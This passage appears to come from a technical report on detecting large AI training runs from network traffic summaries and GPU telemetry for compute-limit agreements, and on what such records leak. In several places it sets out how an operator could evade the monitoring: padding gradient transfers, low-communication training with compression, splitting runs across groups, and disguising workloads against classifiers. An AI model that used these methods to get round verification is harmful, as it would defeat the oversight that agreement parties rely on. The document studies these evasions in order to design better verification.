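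Take the four flows from the Count-Min example: A to B and C to D with 6,000 MB each, a backup with 400 MB and log messages with 50 MB. Suppose that C to D and the logs reach level 1, and only the logs reach level 2. To count the flows, the verifier starts at level 2, which has one flow, and works back:

| Level | Double the result from the level below | Subtract flows already counted there | Add flows that didn't reach it | Result |
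|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | Logs: 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | Logs: 1 | C to D: 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | C to D and logs: 2 | A to B and backup: 2 | 4 |

Replacing each 1 with the flow's size gives 50 MB at level 2, 6,050 MB at level 1 and 12,450 MB at level 0, which is the correct total. These answers are exact because the lists here contain every flow. In practice, the lists hold only the largest flows, and the doubled result from the next level provides an estimate for the missing small flows.

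The same calculation works for any sum over the flows in which a flow's contribution grows no faster than the square of its size. This includes entropy, a measure of how evenly the traffic is spread. For *n* equal flows, entropy is log₂ *n*, which gives 2 bits for the ring's four flows and about 14 bits for the 16,368 equal flows of all-to-all traffic from one port.

Liu and colleagues tested UnivMon on recordings from 10 Gb/s internet links. With 600 kB of memory in total, it found heavy hitters, counted distinct sources and detected changes between windows at the same time. Its error was at most 3.6 percentage points higher than that of specialized sketches given 600 kB for each task. With Count-Min in place of Count Sketch, UnivMon could no longer estimate entropy or distinct sources accurately. Unlike a traffic matrix, UnivMon can't show whether particular sources tend to send to particular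 destinations.

Like Count-Min, a universal sketch would be more useful at the edge than on training links, especially if the verifier thinks of a new question after the agreement has specified the monitoring equipment.

### What different windows show of a training step

A traffic matrix covering a whole day could correctly show the groups of servers without showing any training steps. Whether the steps are visible depends on how long a period the matrix covers.

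Suppose a training step takes ten seconds. A server computes for the first eight seconds without sending anything, then sends 40 GB/s for the last two, or 80 GB per step. The table shows what a monitor on the server's port would record if the first window began at the start of a step.

| Window | Bytes in successive windows | What a reader can infer | Record for 100,000 ports in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
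| 1 second | Eight windows of zero, then 40 GB and 40 GB, repeating | A ten-second step with a two-second burst of 80 GB | 69 GB |
| 15 seconds | 80 GB, 160 GB, 80 GB, 160 GB | A pattern that repeats every 30 seconds | 4.6 GB |
| 5 minutes | 2.4 TB every time | An average of 8 GB/s | 230 MB |

With 15-second windows, a 10-second step can look like a 30-second one. The bursts end at 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds, so the first window contains one burst, the second contains two, and the pattern then repeats. A 30-second step that sent 80 GB in its first half and 160 GB in its second would produce the same record. This effect is called aliasing in signal processing. Reading a period reliably requires windows shorter than half of it, which here means less than five seconds.

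The five-minute record is the same as that of a storage system sending a steady 8 GB/s. In ordinary network monitoring, operators typically poll switch counters every five minutes, according to *Measurement-based Resource Allocation and Control in Data Centers* (Popescu, 2024).

A small ripple would remain if the step didn't fit evenly into the window. With a step of 10.3 seconds, some five-minute windows would contain 29 bursts and others 30, a difference of about 3 percent that normal variation could easily hide. A ten-second window would also hide the rhythm if the step fit evenly into it, because each window would contain exactly 80 GB.

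Long windows still show when a run starts and stops. They also reveal less about the model and its training setup, which the prover may prefer. A verifier could combine long and short windows by keeping a traffic matrix every five minutes and a byte count for each port every second. For 100,000 accelerators with four partners each, the matrices would add about 1.8 GB a day to the 69 GB a day of port counts. The combined record would show which groups of accelerators communicate and the rhythm of their traffic, but not which partner received which burst.

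### Measuring rates by the millisecond

One-second windows would be too long to isolate the 0.12-second burst in each one-second step of the earlier example. Switches can measure faster, but this takes a good deal of work. In *High-Resolution Measurement of Data Center Microbursts*, Zhang, Liu and Zeng measured traffic at Facebook in intervals of tens to hundreds of microseconds. Their method required changes to the switch software and covered only a few switches, one port at a time.

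Meta's Millisampler runs on servers instead. *A Microscopic View of Bursts, Buffer Contention, and Loss in Data Centers* (Ghabashneh, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the small program in the operating system that adds each packet's length to one of 2,000 counters, according to when the packet arrived. If each counter covers 100 microseconds, 1 millisecond or 10 milliseconds, a run lasts 0.2, 2 or 20 seconds respectively. Only the 20-second run is long enough to contain a complete ten-second step.

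Millisampler takes 3.6 MB of memory on average and 88 nanoseconds per packet, about a third of the time a standard packet-capture program needs. At that speed, one processor core could handle about 11 million packets a second, slightly fewer than a 400 Gb/s port sends at full load. Meta runs it for short periods on all its servers and keeps the results for about a week.

Comparing traffic across servers requires accurate clocks. When Ghabashneh and colleagues simultaneously sent bursts to eight servers in one rack, Millisampler recorded the start in the same millisecond on all eight. Results at 100-microsecond intervals were less reliable. The measured rates often exceeded the speed of the link because the receiving network card can combine packets into blocks of up to 64 kB before Millisampler counts them.

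Like PSketch, Millisampler would miss RoCEv2 transfers, so a verifier couldn't use it as it is. However, a tap could use the same method. Recording one 8-byte counter every 10 milliseconds would produce 2,000 counters (16 kB) per port every 20 seconds, or 2.9 MB an hour.

### Compressing a rate curve with wavelets

Most of those readings contain little information, because training traffic stays near zero for long stretches and then jumps. A wavelet transform takes advantage of this by replacing a series of readings with sums and differences. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *μMon*, illustrate it with eight byte or packet counts:

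| Step | Sums | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Original counts | 7, 9, 6, 3, 2, 4, 4, 6 | |
| Combine neighboring pairs | 16, 9, 6, 10 | −2, 3, −2, −2 |
| Combine the sums | 25, 16 | 7, −4 |
| Combine again | 41 | 9 |

A reader can recover the original counts exactly from eight numbers, the last sum and the seven differences. Adding the difference to half the sum gives the first number of each pair, and subtracting it from half the sum gives the second. Zheng and colleagues drop the three differences of −2 and treat them as zero. The remaining five numbers give 8, 8, 6, 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5. The total is still 41, and the curve has roughly the same shape.

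WaveSketch is a Count-Min grid that stores a compressed rate curve in place of each counter. To compress a curve, it gives differences from later rounds less weight, then keeps the largest differences. With eight rounds and 32 differences kept, a series of 2,000 readings shrinks to about 2.8 percent of its original size.

Zheng and colleagues simulated a network of 16 servers with 100 Gb/s links, carrying web-search and data-processing traffic. WaveSketch estimated each flow's rate in windows of 8.192 microseconds with an average error below 10 percent, and sent about 5 Mb/s of data per server. Copying 64 bytes of every packet would have taken about 2 Gb/s. A version for a programmable switch chip was nearly as accurate, but used 77 percent of one type of the chip's arithmetic units.

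A verifier doesn't need such short windows to see training steps. At 5 Mb/s per server, 100,000 servers would produce 225 TB an hour. Zheng and colleagues say the compression becomes less effective when windows reach hundreds of milliseconds, because each flow then has too few readings. This should matter less for training, where the same flows can last for days.

With 10-millisecond windows, 2,048 readings cover 20.48 seconds, or about two ten-second steps. Each sudden change in rate affects at most one difference in each of the eight rounds. The rate changes suddenly at the beginning and end of each step's burst, so two steps need at most about 32 differences. If the bursts were perfectly flat, WaveSketch could therefore keep the curve almost exactly. Real bursts are uneven, and the compression would lose some of their smaller variations.

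### Reading the period from the curve

Zheng and colleagues use their curves to diagnose problems such as gaps in a slow transfer. To find the length of a training step, an analyst would first rebuild the curve from the sums and differences, then compute its autocorrelation by multiplying each reading by the one a fixed number of windows later and adding up the products. The total is largest when this delay matches the length of the step.

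In the ten-second example with one-second windows, a delay of ten windows lines up both 40 GB readings with those of the next step, adding 40² + 40² = 3,200 per step. A delay of nine or eleven windows lines up only one reading and adds 1,600, and a delay of two to eight windows adds nothing. The peak at ten windows gives the step length, and further peaks appear at 20, 30 and so on.

A Fourier transform, which breaks a curve down into regular waves, gives the same result in another form. The strongest waves would be at 0.1 cycles per second and its multiples. *Towards a Cost vs. Quality Sweet Spot for Monitoring Networks* (2021) treats monitoring data as signals in this way and mentions earlier work that used Fourier transforms to find network faults.

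With a longer record, the verifier can estimate the average step length to a precision much finer than the length of the window. An hour contains 360 steps, so 359 intervals separate the first burst from the last. If the verifier knows the time between those two bursts to within a second, the average step length is accurate to about 3 milliseconds. The verifier must also count the steps correctly, which may be difficult if the run pauses to save a copy of the model or the steps vary in length.

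## What large training looks like in a traffic summary

Huawei Cloud reconstructs the timelines of training jobs from flow records. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which Huawei Cloud researchers built with the Chinese University of Hong Kong to find out why training jobs slow down. The system has run since October 2024 on a platform that provides GPUs for training language models. The provider knows which machines each customer has rented, but customers keep their settings private, so it doesn't know which machines work together or how they divide up the model. A verifier would start with much the same information.

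Switches on the platform copy packets to a separate server, which turns them into flow records that also list the switches each flow passed through. A pair of GPUs produces several records in every training step, so these records are more like message records than like the flow records of a switch with a 30-minute timer.

### Grouping machines that communicate

LLMPrism starts with each GPU in its own group. It then goes through one minute of records and, for each record, merges the sender's group with the receiver's. GPUs in different jobs don't need to exchange data, so each remaining group should belong to a single job.

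Tensor parallelism makes it harder to tell which GPUs share a job, because its traffic usually stays inside one server and never reaches the switches. Suppose a job runs on servers A and B, which have two GPUs each. A's first GPU exchanges data with B's first, and A's second with B's second. The switch records then show two separate groups, although all four GPUs work on the same job. LLMPrism uses the provider's list of which GPUs sit in which server to merge groups that occupy exactly the same servers.

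Grouping takes little memory. For each endpoint, the monitor stores the ID number of another endpoint in the same group, and following these numbers leads to one member that represents the group. With 4 bytes for the ID number and 4 bytes for the group's size, 100,000 endpoints take 800 kB, however many flows pass. The monitor can discard each record as soon as it has used it. Taps can be anywhere in the network, because a second record of the same flow only links endpoints that are already in the same group.

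Konishi and colleagues could not tell how many of the bytes counted at their switch ports came from each job. Around the peak of one job, traffic between a pod's servers and its switches ranged from 255 to 627 GB/s within a few seconds, and another job on six servers in the same pod inflated these figures.

Jiang and colleagues tested the grouping on an internal cluster of 2,880 GPUs. LLMPrism found 19 training jobs in one minute of records, and the teams that ran the jobs helped confirm the result by hand.

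A prover could deliberately confuse the method, because one record is enough to merge two groups. A server that sent a packet to every other server would turn the whole cluster into one group. To prevent this, the verifier could ignore pairs that exchange less than an agreed number of bytes. Hiding a group would take more work, but a prover could pass data between GPUs through a machine missing from the list of endpoints. If the verifier added every machine to the list, shared storage servers would link unrelated jobs.

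### Finding the steps and the gradients

Within each group, LLMPrism divides each pair's records into training steps. Transfers within a step follow one another closely, and a much longer gap separates one step from the next. LLMPrism goes through the gaps in order, uses Bayesian online changepoint detection to calculate the probability that the pattern has just changed, and marks a step boundary where that probability exceeds 95 percent.

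It then counts how many different transfer sizes each pair uses in a step, and takes the most common count over all steps. Pipeline parallelism sends the same amount of data for every small batch of text, so the count is one. Gradients usually travel as several transfers of different sizes, so a higher count indicates data parallelism. This helps a verifier tell training from inference, which has no gradients to share.

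LLMPrism's rule depends on how training software cuts up the gradients. In the four-server example, a pipeline that handled eight passages at a time would send 67 MB from A to B four times per step, and the ring would send pieces of exactly 1 GB. Each would use a single transfer size, so LLMPrism would mistake the ring for a pipeline.

LLMPrism corrects some errors of this kind by checking labels across the whole group. If A and B share gradients, and B and C do too, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group, and LLMPrism relabels that pair if necessary. This can't help if the rule has mislabeled every pair, as it would in the ring. A prover could exploit this by padding all gradient transfers to one size, which would use some extra bandwidth.

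The end of a burst of gradient traffic marks the end of each training step. LLMPrism uses these points to build a communication timeline for every GPU and treats the gaps between communication as computation.

Jiang and colleagues checked the parallelism labels on five jobs whose true settings they knew, each using 1,024 GPUs. With one minute of records, the labels were 100 percent accurate. Without the correction step, accuracy was 96 percent with one minute and 99.6 percent with ten. They also checked the timeline of another 1,024-GPU job against logs from the training software. The error stayed within 0.3 percent, or about 30 milliseconds for a ten-second step.

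All the test jobs belonged to Huawei's own teams, who weren't hiding anything, because other customers' settings were private. The jobs were also all training jobs, so the tests show that LLMPrism can separate one training run from another, but not whether it would mistake a large inference service or a scientific simulation for training.

Grouping would also work with much sparser sampling. If a switch samples one packet in 400,000, the flow from A to B in the four-server example still yields about 220 samples in a minute of one-second steps, and one sample is enough to merge two groups. The test of transfer sizes would fail even at one packet in 20,000, because the 23 percent error in a step's total would make equal transfers look unequal.

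### Measuring the gap between training and inference

The simplest test for training is to measure the volume of traffic between servers. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a prototype of this test, which the two built in SPAR, a mentoring program for AI safety research. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal to restrict the bandwidth between pods, supervised them.

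The prototype ran on two servers with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs each and a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link between them. A small program on each server reported that server's byte and packet counters every 15 seconds. The researchers trained a language model with 8 billion weights and a smaller one of a different design, and then ran models that produce text, images and video.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
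|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.2 GB/s, and nothing in between |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kB/s |
| Generating text | About 10 kB/s |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin set the limit at 1 MB/s. Ordinary training exceeded it by a factor of at least 2,000, and all three kinds of inference stayed below it. A separate alarm went off if the servers exchanged more than 2 GB in an hour. That alarm might be too strict for images, because a service that averaged 700 kB/s for an hour would send 2.5 GB, and the image test ran at only one request every two seconds.

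Loading a model onto the GPUs also exceeded the limit, though the traffic went in only one direction. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, judging the total over a longer period, or loading models from a server the verifier trusts.

They also tried to evade their own limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which servers train separately for many steps before combining their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the bursts still set off the alarm. Smoothing out the bursts wouldn't have helped. The original 10 TB would take about 83 minutes to send at 2 GB/s, and spreading 100 GB over that time would still produce 20 MB/s of traffic.

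Compression could make more of a difference. Scher and Thiergart cite a method that compressed gradients 117-fold without harming the result, but only in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. The same reduction would bring 20 MB/s down to about 0.17 MB/s, well under the limit. The prototype tested only a basic version of DiLoCo.

### The same gap for very large models

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also estimate the gap between training and inference traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per number, its gradients take up 1.342 TB, which each copy of the model sends and receives in every step. If a step lasts ten seconds, that is about 270 GB/s in both directions combined. For inference, they assume 72 GPUs that each generate 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token, or about 1.4 MB/s. They round the two figures to 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>6</sup>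 bytes a second, a ratio of 100,000.

The inference figure is higher than the limit that worked on four GPUs, and slightly above the 1 to 10 Mb/s (up to 1.25 MB/s) that Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend as a starting point for negotiation. A limit for real data centers would therefore need to depend on the number of GPUs behind each link and on what they serve.

Scher and Thiergart made a similar calculation for Llama 3.1, Meta's model with 405 billion weights, using pods of 128 H100 GPUs. The gradients take up about 812 GB and a step lasts 6.2 seconds, so each pod must send 131 GB/s. During inference, text enters the pod at only 85 kB/s, about 1.5 million times less.

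Scher and Thiergart also account for low-communication training. Exchanging gradients 100 times less often and compressing them 100-fold would reduce the pod's traffic to 13.1 MB/s, still about 150 times the inference figure. They suggest a limit of 1 Mb/s (125 kB/s) between pods, which would make even this kind of training about 100 times slower. Loading the model through such a link would take 75 days, so they propose occasionally opening a faster connection, perhaps once every 48 hours.

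### A proposed cap on each pod

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* applies the same idea to whole data centers. The company proposes dividing all GPUs into pods, such as one rack of 72 NVIDIA GPUs, that are just large enough to serve today's largest models. A device at the edge of each pod would limit the pod's traffic to 1 Gb/s in each direction, averaged over a minute. A router that both sides had agreed on would send each request to a random pod.

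Lucid claims this would make training a model ten times the size of today's largest at least 350 times slower. No one has built or attacked the design, and Lucid says an AI research tool generated the appendix containing the estimate. Readers can still check the estimate's main steps.

The appendix assumes a model with 60 trillion weights, whose training data structures fill the memory of 16 pods, so the operator would have to split it into a 16-stage pipeline. Each token crosses 15 stage boundaries going forward and 15 going back, at about 32 kB each time, or roughly 1 MB in total. A pod limited to 125 MB/s could handle about 127 tokens a second. Because the router picks pods at random, only one delivery in 16 would reach a pod that holds the right stage, which reduces the rate to about eight tokens a second. Without limits, each pod could process 12,000 tokens a second, so the limits make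 training about 1,500 times slower. Lucid then assumes that the operator compresses the traffic fourfold, which reduces the slowdown to about 375 times.

Most of this slowdown comes from assigning pods to routers at random. If an operator could choose which pods sit behind which router, it could place all copies of one stage together, and the slowdown would drop to about 25. Lucid recommends that auditors assign pods to routers at random and change the assignment regularly.

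The claim also applies only to models too large for one pod. Lucid's cap would slow DiLoCo training of a small model much less. The bursts in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment were at most 1.6 times the cap, so the cap would have slowed the run only a little. Lucid says that training within one pod is outside the scope of its design.

### Inference that looks like training

All of these limits assume that inference sends little more than users' requests and answers between pods. That is often untrue of large services.

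When a language model reads a prompt, it computes a large set of intermediate numbers, called the KV cache, that it uses to write each token of the answer. Reading the prompt (prefill) and writing the answer (decode) strain different parts of the hardware, so many services now run them on separate servers and send the cache from the prefill server to the decode server. According to *Lynx* (2026), a single long request can produce a 23.5 GB cache, which takes about two seconds to cross a 100 Gb/s link.

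*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports that servers with eight H200 GPUs produce this data at about 0.8 to 60 Gb/s, depending on the model and the length of the prompt. At these rates, a 512-GPU cluster that only reads prompts would send out 3.8 Tb/s when running one conventional model. Newer designs that keep a smaller cache need far less bandwidth, and the same cluster would send out 170 Gb/s when running one of them, the trillion-weight model Ring-2.5-1T.

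The table converts these figures to 128 GPUs, the size of Scher and Thiergart's pod. The comparison is approximate because the models and GPUs differ.

| Workload on 128 GPUs | Data sent or received in one direction |
|---|---|
| Text for inference, Llama 3.1 405B | 85 kB/s |
| Low-communication training, Llama 3.1 405B | 13 MB/s |
| Reading prompts, model with a small cache | 5.3 GB/s |
| Reading prompts, conventional model | 119 GB/s |
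| Ordinary data-parallel training, Llama 3.1 405B | 131 GB/s |

Volume alone therefore can't separate training from inference if the link runs between prefill and decode servers. In this comparison, an honest inference service sends 400 to 9,000 times as much data as a training run designed to save bandwidth. An agreement could require both kinds of server to sit in the same pod, so that the cache never crosses a monitored link. That would rule out what *Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes, which is to process long prompts in separate clusters, possibly in different data centers.

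The traffic matrix is better evidence of training than volume is. In an all-reduce, every server sends about as much as it receives, whereas in inference, prefill servers mostly send and decode servers mostly receive. Training steps also repeat, while inference requests arrive irregularly and vary in length. The contrast is weaker in some services, which keep caches in a shared store that many servers read and write. *ARK* (2026) points out that a service knows the destination, size and start time of each cache transfer as soon as the prompt is finished, so an operator could list these transfers for the verifier in advance.

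Mixture-of-experts models are a harder case. Many of their layers consist of separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A large model's experts may be spread over many servers, which then exchange data for every token. Suppose a model has 60 such layers, and each layer sends 7,000 two-byte numbers per token to each of eight experts on other servers. The servers then send about 6.7 MB out for each token and the same amount back. At DeepSeek's 14,800 tokens a second, each eight-GPU server would send about 200 GB/s, or half of what eight 400 Gb/s ports can carry.

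Inference can send as much traffic as many training runs, and that traffic also flows equally in both directions. Its timing differs, because a server generates a token for each user every 10 to 100 milliseconds, while a training step usually takes seconds. The number of GPUs that communicate with each other is probably harder to disguise. *ARK* mentions a standard setup that serves the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3 on 96 GPUs, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say an inference group usually has dozens or low hundreds of accelerators. Separate copies of a model have little reason to communicate, so thousands of GPUs that exchange data steadily for weeks would need an explanation.

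Some honest operators' traffic records would show inference and training in one group of servers. ByteDance's recommendation and advertising systems, for example, keep their models on dedicated servers, according to *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026). Other servers fetch parts of the model over the network to answer requests, and training servers send updates to those dedicated servers.

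Scientific computing can also resemble training in a traffic summary. A weather simulation on many GPUs typically divides the atmosphere into blocks, and neighboring blocks exchange data at every time step, so its traffic is also regular and goes both ways. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this case. The GPUs that exchange data would usually form a grid instead of the rings or all-to-all groups used in training, but nobody appears to have measured how reliably the two can be told apart from a summary.

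### Training that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning improves a model by letting it attempt tasks and adjusting its weights according to the results. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which are ordinary inference, and the adjustments may need only a small group of GPUs, so a monitor would mainly record inference.

The updated weights do have to reach the servers that make the attempts. If each pod received a new copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B every hour, it would take in 812 GB per hour, an average of 226 MB/s. That is nearly twice Lucid's cap, but the traffic would look like model loading. A rule that exempted loading would also exempt these updates, unless it limited how often a pod could load a model.

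The verifier would also need to monitor the right network. *DualPath* (2026) explains that a standard NVIDIA cluster has separate networks for traffic between GPUs and for storage, and that the storage network carries saved copies of models. Updated weights could travel over the storage network, where a tap on the GPU network would miss them.

Developers increasingly use models to write training text for other models. Scher and Thiergart warn that if most of the computation moved into producing that text, a limit on traffic between pods would barely slow a developer down.

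LoRA, a common way of adapting a finished model, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. If the added weights equaled 0.5 percent of the weights in Llama 3.1 405B, the gradients would shrink from 812 GB to about 4 GB per step, or about 650 MB/s for steps of 6.2 seconds, which a monitor would still notice. At the same percentage, the gradients for a model with 8 billion weights would take up 80 MB, and the whole job might run on one server and send nothing over the network.

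The same is true of any training that fits inside one pod. Lucid's figures imply that a rack of 72 GPUs can perform at most 7.2×10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, so it would take at least 161 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Such a run might send out only an occasional saved copy of the model. The verifier would have to rely on the pod's size or on evidence from the GPUs themselves.

### Evidence from the chips

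GPUs already measure their own activity, and two recent studies try to recognize training from these measurements. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters once a second on nine NVIDIA GPU models. The counters include power draw, temperature, memory use and the data passing between the GPU and the rest of the server. They collected 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

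One classifier correctly identified whether a GPU was training 98.2 percent of the time. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference because it has to calculate gradients as well as results, which is one reason the classifier works. A prover can spread the extra power use over time but can't avoid it.

The classifier labeled about 3 percent of the other workloads as training. At that error rate, it would flag around 3,000 GPUs at any moment in a data center that used 100,000 GPUs only for inference. Longer observation would help only if the errors were random, but the classifier may mislabel some kinds of work every time.

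Rahman and Tajdari also designed 20 kinds of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round of attacks. It then recognized at least 99.6 percent of training that used several GPUs, even under disguises not included in its training. Detection rates were worst, between 43 and 87 percent, when the attacker had studied an earlier version of the classifier. The lowest rate was for LoRA training mixed with inference, which is also among the hardest cases for a network monitor.

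No test used more than eight GPUs, and the attackers could not alter the counters. A data-center operator normally could, so the method requires hardware that protects and signs the readings. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* examines a narrower problem, recognizing language-model training from one GPU's power readings. Neither study tested network summaries, but these would complement readings from the chips. Network records show which GPUs work together, and the chips' counters cover training whose traffic never crosses a tap.

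### An upper bound on training compute

Many proposed limits are set in FLOP, which a traffic record doesn't contain. The size of a group and the time it spends working together still give an upper bound:

operations ≤ number of GPUs × seconds × peak operations per second for each GPU

Jiang and colleagues say that training Llama 3 405B took 54 days, or 4.67 million seconds, on 16,384 H100 GPUs. An H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second, so the run used at most about 7.6×10<sup>25</sup> operations.

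Meta's figure is 3.8×10<sup>25</sup>, half of the bound. Such a gap is normal because GPUs in training spend much of their time waiting for data. Lucid's appendix cites 38 to 43 percent of peak speed for this run. At that rate, 54 days would give only 2.9 to 3.3×10<sup>25</sup>, so the training probably took longer than Jiang and colleagues say. A verifier who used too short a duration would set the bound too low, so start and end times need to come from the record itself.

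The bound also depends on the precision of the numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would raise the bound to about 1.5×10<sup>26</sup>. Some developers already train partly in 8-bit precision, so an agreement would have to specify which operations count.

The table shows how long groups of different sizes would need at an H100's 16-bit peak speed.

| GPUs in the group | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
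|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 1,024 | 113 days | 3.1 years |
| 5,000 | 23 days | 231 days |
| 16,384 | 7 days | 71 days |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |

If the limit were 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a verifier could ignore an isolated pod of 128 GPUs for more than two years, because the pod would take that long to reach the limit. Google's pods have more than 9,000 chips. A pod of 9,000 chips would reach the limit in 13 days if each chip were as fast as an H100.

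This calculation needs only a small record. A list that gives each of 100,000 endpoints a 4-byte group number takes 400 kB, so hourly lists for 54 days total about 520 MB. The verifier adds up each group's GPU-hours and multiplies the sum by the peak speed.

If the record is complete, a low result shows that a group could not have reached the limit. A high result could also come from a large inference service with a shared cache, which would accumulate GPU-hours just as quickly. After a high result, the operator would have to account for that time in some other way, such as by letting the verifier re-run part of the work.

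Splitting a run is the obvious way to evade the bound. An operator could train on one group for six days, save the model to storage and continue on another group, and neither group would reach the limit. Several sites could also train together and exchange data only rarely. Defining groups by a day of traffic instead of an hour would help to find these exchanges. If the record leaves out storage traffic, the verifier would have to add up the operations of all the groups at a site, and the total for a large data center would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> within days. Scher and Thiergart's broader proposal, compute accounting, starts from that total and subtracts the chip-hours that the operator can prove it spent on permitted work.

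## What a summary gives away and how to limit it

The records that let a verifier find a training run also reveal details about it. Baker and colleagues want verification to protect models, data and code, especially from theft. A summary without payloads contains none of these, but a competitor can learn from it how large a model the operator is building, how the operator splits up the work and how smoothly the run is going. A summary of traffic at the edge of the data center can also reveal information about users.

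| What the operator wants kept secret | Records that reveal it | Records that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data and code | Full capture, and sampled payloads in fragments | Any record without payloads |
| Size of the model | Bytes per training step | Byte totals over windows much longer than a step |
| How the operator splits up the model | Flow records, message records, a traffic matrix of single accelerators | Byte totals for whole pods |
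| Efficiency of the run | Byte counts every second or faster | Hourly byte counts |
| Start and end of each run | Regular byte counts, even hourly ones | One total for several months |
| Topics of users' conversations | The size and time of each packet at the edge | Hourly totals for all users together |

### Working back to the model

The size of the model is the easiest secret to recover. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that each copy of DeepSeek-R1 sends 1.342 TB of gradients per step, and dividing that by two bytes per weight gives the model's 671 billion weights.

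Estimating the number of weights from traffic takes some guessing. The same traffic implies half as many weights if the operator sends gradients at four bytes per number instead of two. The estimate also depends on the all-reduce. In a ring of *n* copies, each copy sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of its gradients, which is 1 for two copies, 1.5 for four and almost 2 for many. But flow records show how many copies are in the ring, and only a few number formats are in common use, so an outsider would be left with two or three candidates.

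Message records reveal more of the design. In the four-server example, a pipeline that handles eight passages of 2,048 tokens at a time sends 67 MB from A to B. Dividing by 16,384 tokens and two bytes per value gives the model's width, 2,048, which is the number of values it carries from layer to layer for each token. The width and the number of layers largely determine the model's size.

Step times reveal how efficiently the run uses its chips. In the earlier example of a ten-second step, one-second counts show that communication takes up a fifth of the time. An outsider who also knows the number of GPUs and can estimate the tokens per step can work out roughly what the training costs. Jiang and colleagues report that companies renting GPUs usually withhold such performance data even from the provider, which could use it to fix slow jobs.

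Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that traffic reports could leak something about the models, but think the risk is easy to reduce and mention encrypting the traffic. Encryption wouldn't hide a model's size, because the transfers would stay about the same size.

### What packets at the edge reveal about users

An observer can record the timing, direction and size of packets even when a service encrypts its conversations (*SkillWatermark*, 2026). In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) found that this information is often enough to tell whether a conversation is about a chosen sensitive topic. For 17 of the 28 commercial language models they tested, they estimate that an observer could pick out 5 to 20 percent of the conversations on the topic with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it.

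Models from Google and Amazon leaked less information. McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures, each of which reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. They also worked with providers to introduce some initial protections. *NetEcho* (2025) adds that packet lengths can reveal the approximate lengths of the tokens in a reply, which helps an observer guess its text.

McDonald and Bar Or were concerned with internet providers, governments and eavesdroppers on local networks. A rival government that received header-only capture from the edge under an agreement would be in the same position, because the headers and timestamps contain all three kinds of information. Per-connection flow records are safer but still reveal the total length of each exchange. Earlier work that McDonald and Bar Or cite found that the length of a reply can reveal, for example, the language of a translation.

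A verifier looking for large training runs doesn't need data on single conversations. Counting bytes by destination network makes it harder for a prover to split up a transfer, and it also hides most individual users. But it doesn't protect someone who is the only user on a small network.

### Longer windows and larger groups

The simplest protection is to release less detail, such as only hourly totals. A copy of DeepSeek-R1 that sends 1.342 TB in each ten-second step sends 483 TB in an hour, but 720 steps of 0.67 TB or 180 steps of 2.68 TB would give the same total. If the verifier knows only this total and that a step lasts between 5 and 20 seconds, the model could have between about 335 billion and 1.3 trillion weights.

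This protection fails if another record gives the step length, so adding one-second byte counts for each port would reveal the size of the model.

An operator could instead hide the volume of traffic but keep its timing by reporting each second's bytes as a fraction of the hour's peak. Ten-second training steps would still be visible. The verifier could no longer tell bursts of 40 GB/s from bursts of 40 MB/s, so it would need a rough range for the volume, such as "more than 100 TB an hour," to rule out small jobs.

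Summarizing traffic over larger groups hides how the operator divides the work. A byte total for each pod conceals everything that happens inside the pod, but it also conceals whether the pod took part in a larger ring or exchanged data with storage. The verifier would lose most of the evidence that distinguishes training from a large inference service.

### Replacing addresses with pseudonyms

Addresses reveal a network's layout and can identify customers at its edge. *IP Flow Anonymization Support* (Boschi and Trammell, 2011) describes several ways to disguise the addresses in flow records.

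Truncation sets the last part of each address to zero. Zeroing 8 bits merges up to 256 machines into one entry, so the verifier can no longer count the GPUs in a group, and it needs that count to put an upper bound on training compute. Permutation replaces each address with its own substitute, which keeps the number of distinct machines correct.

The permutation needs a secret key. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in minutes, so anyone who knew the hash function could build a table that turned every pseudonym back into an address. Boschi and Trammell warn against plain hashes for this reason.

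A random permutation also destroys the structure of the addresses, which often shows which machines share a rack. Prefix-preserving anonymization keeps this structure. Under the definition Xu, Fan and colleagues (2002) give in *Prefix-Preserving IP Address Anonymization*, two addresses with the same first *k* bits get pseudonyms with the same first *k* bits. Their method flips or keeps each bit of an address depending on the secret key and the bits before it.

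With four-bit addresses, the result might look like this:

| Machine | Address | Pseudonym |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0010 | 1000 |
| B | 0011 | 1001 |
| C | 1000 | 0101 |

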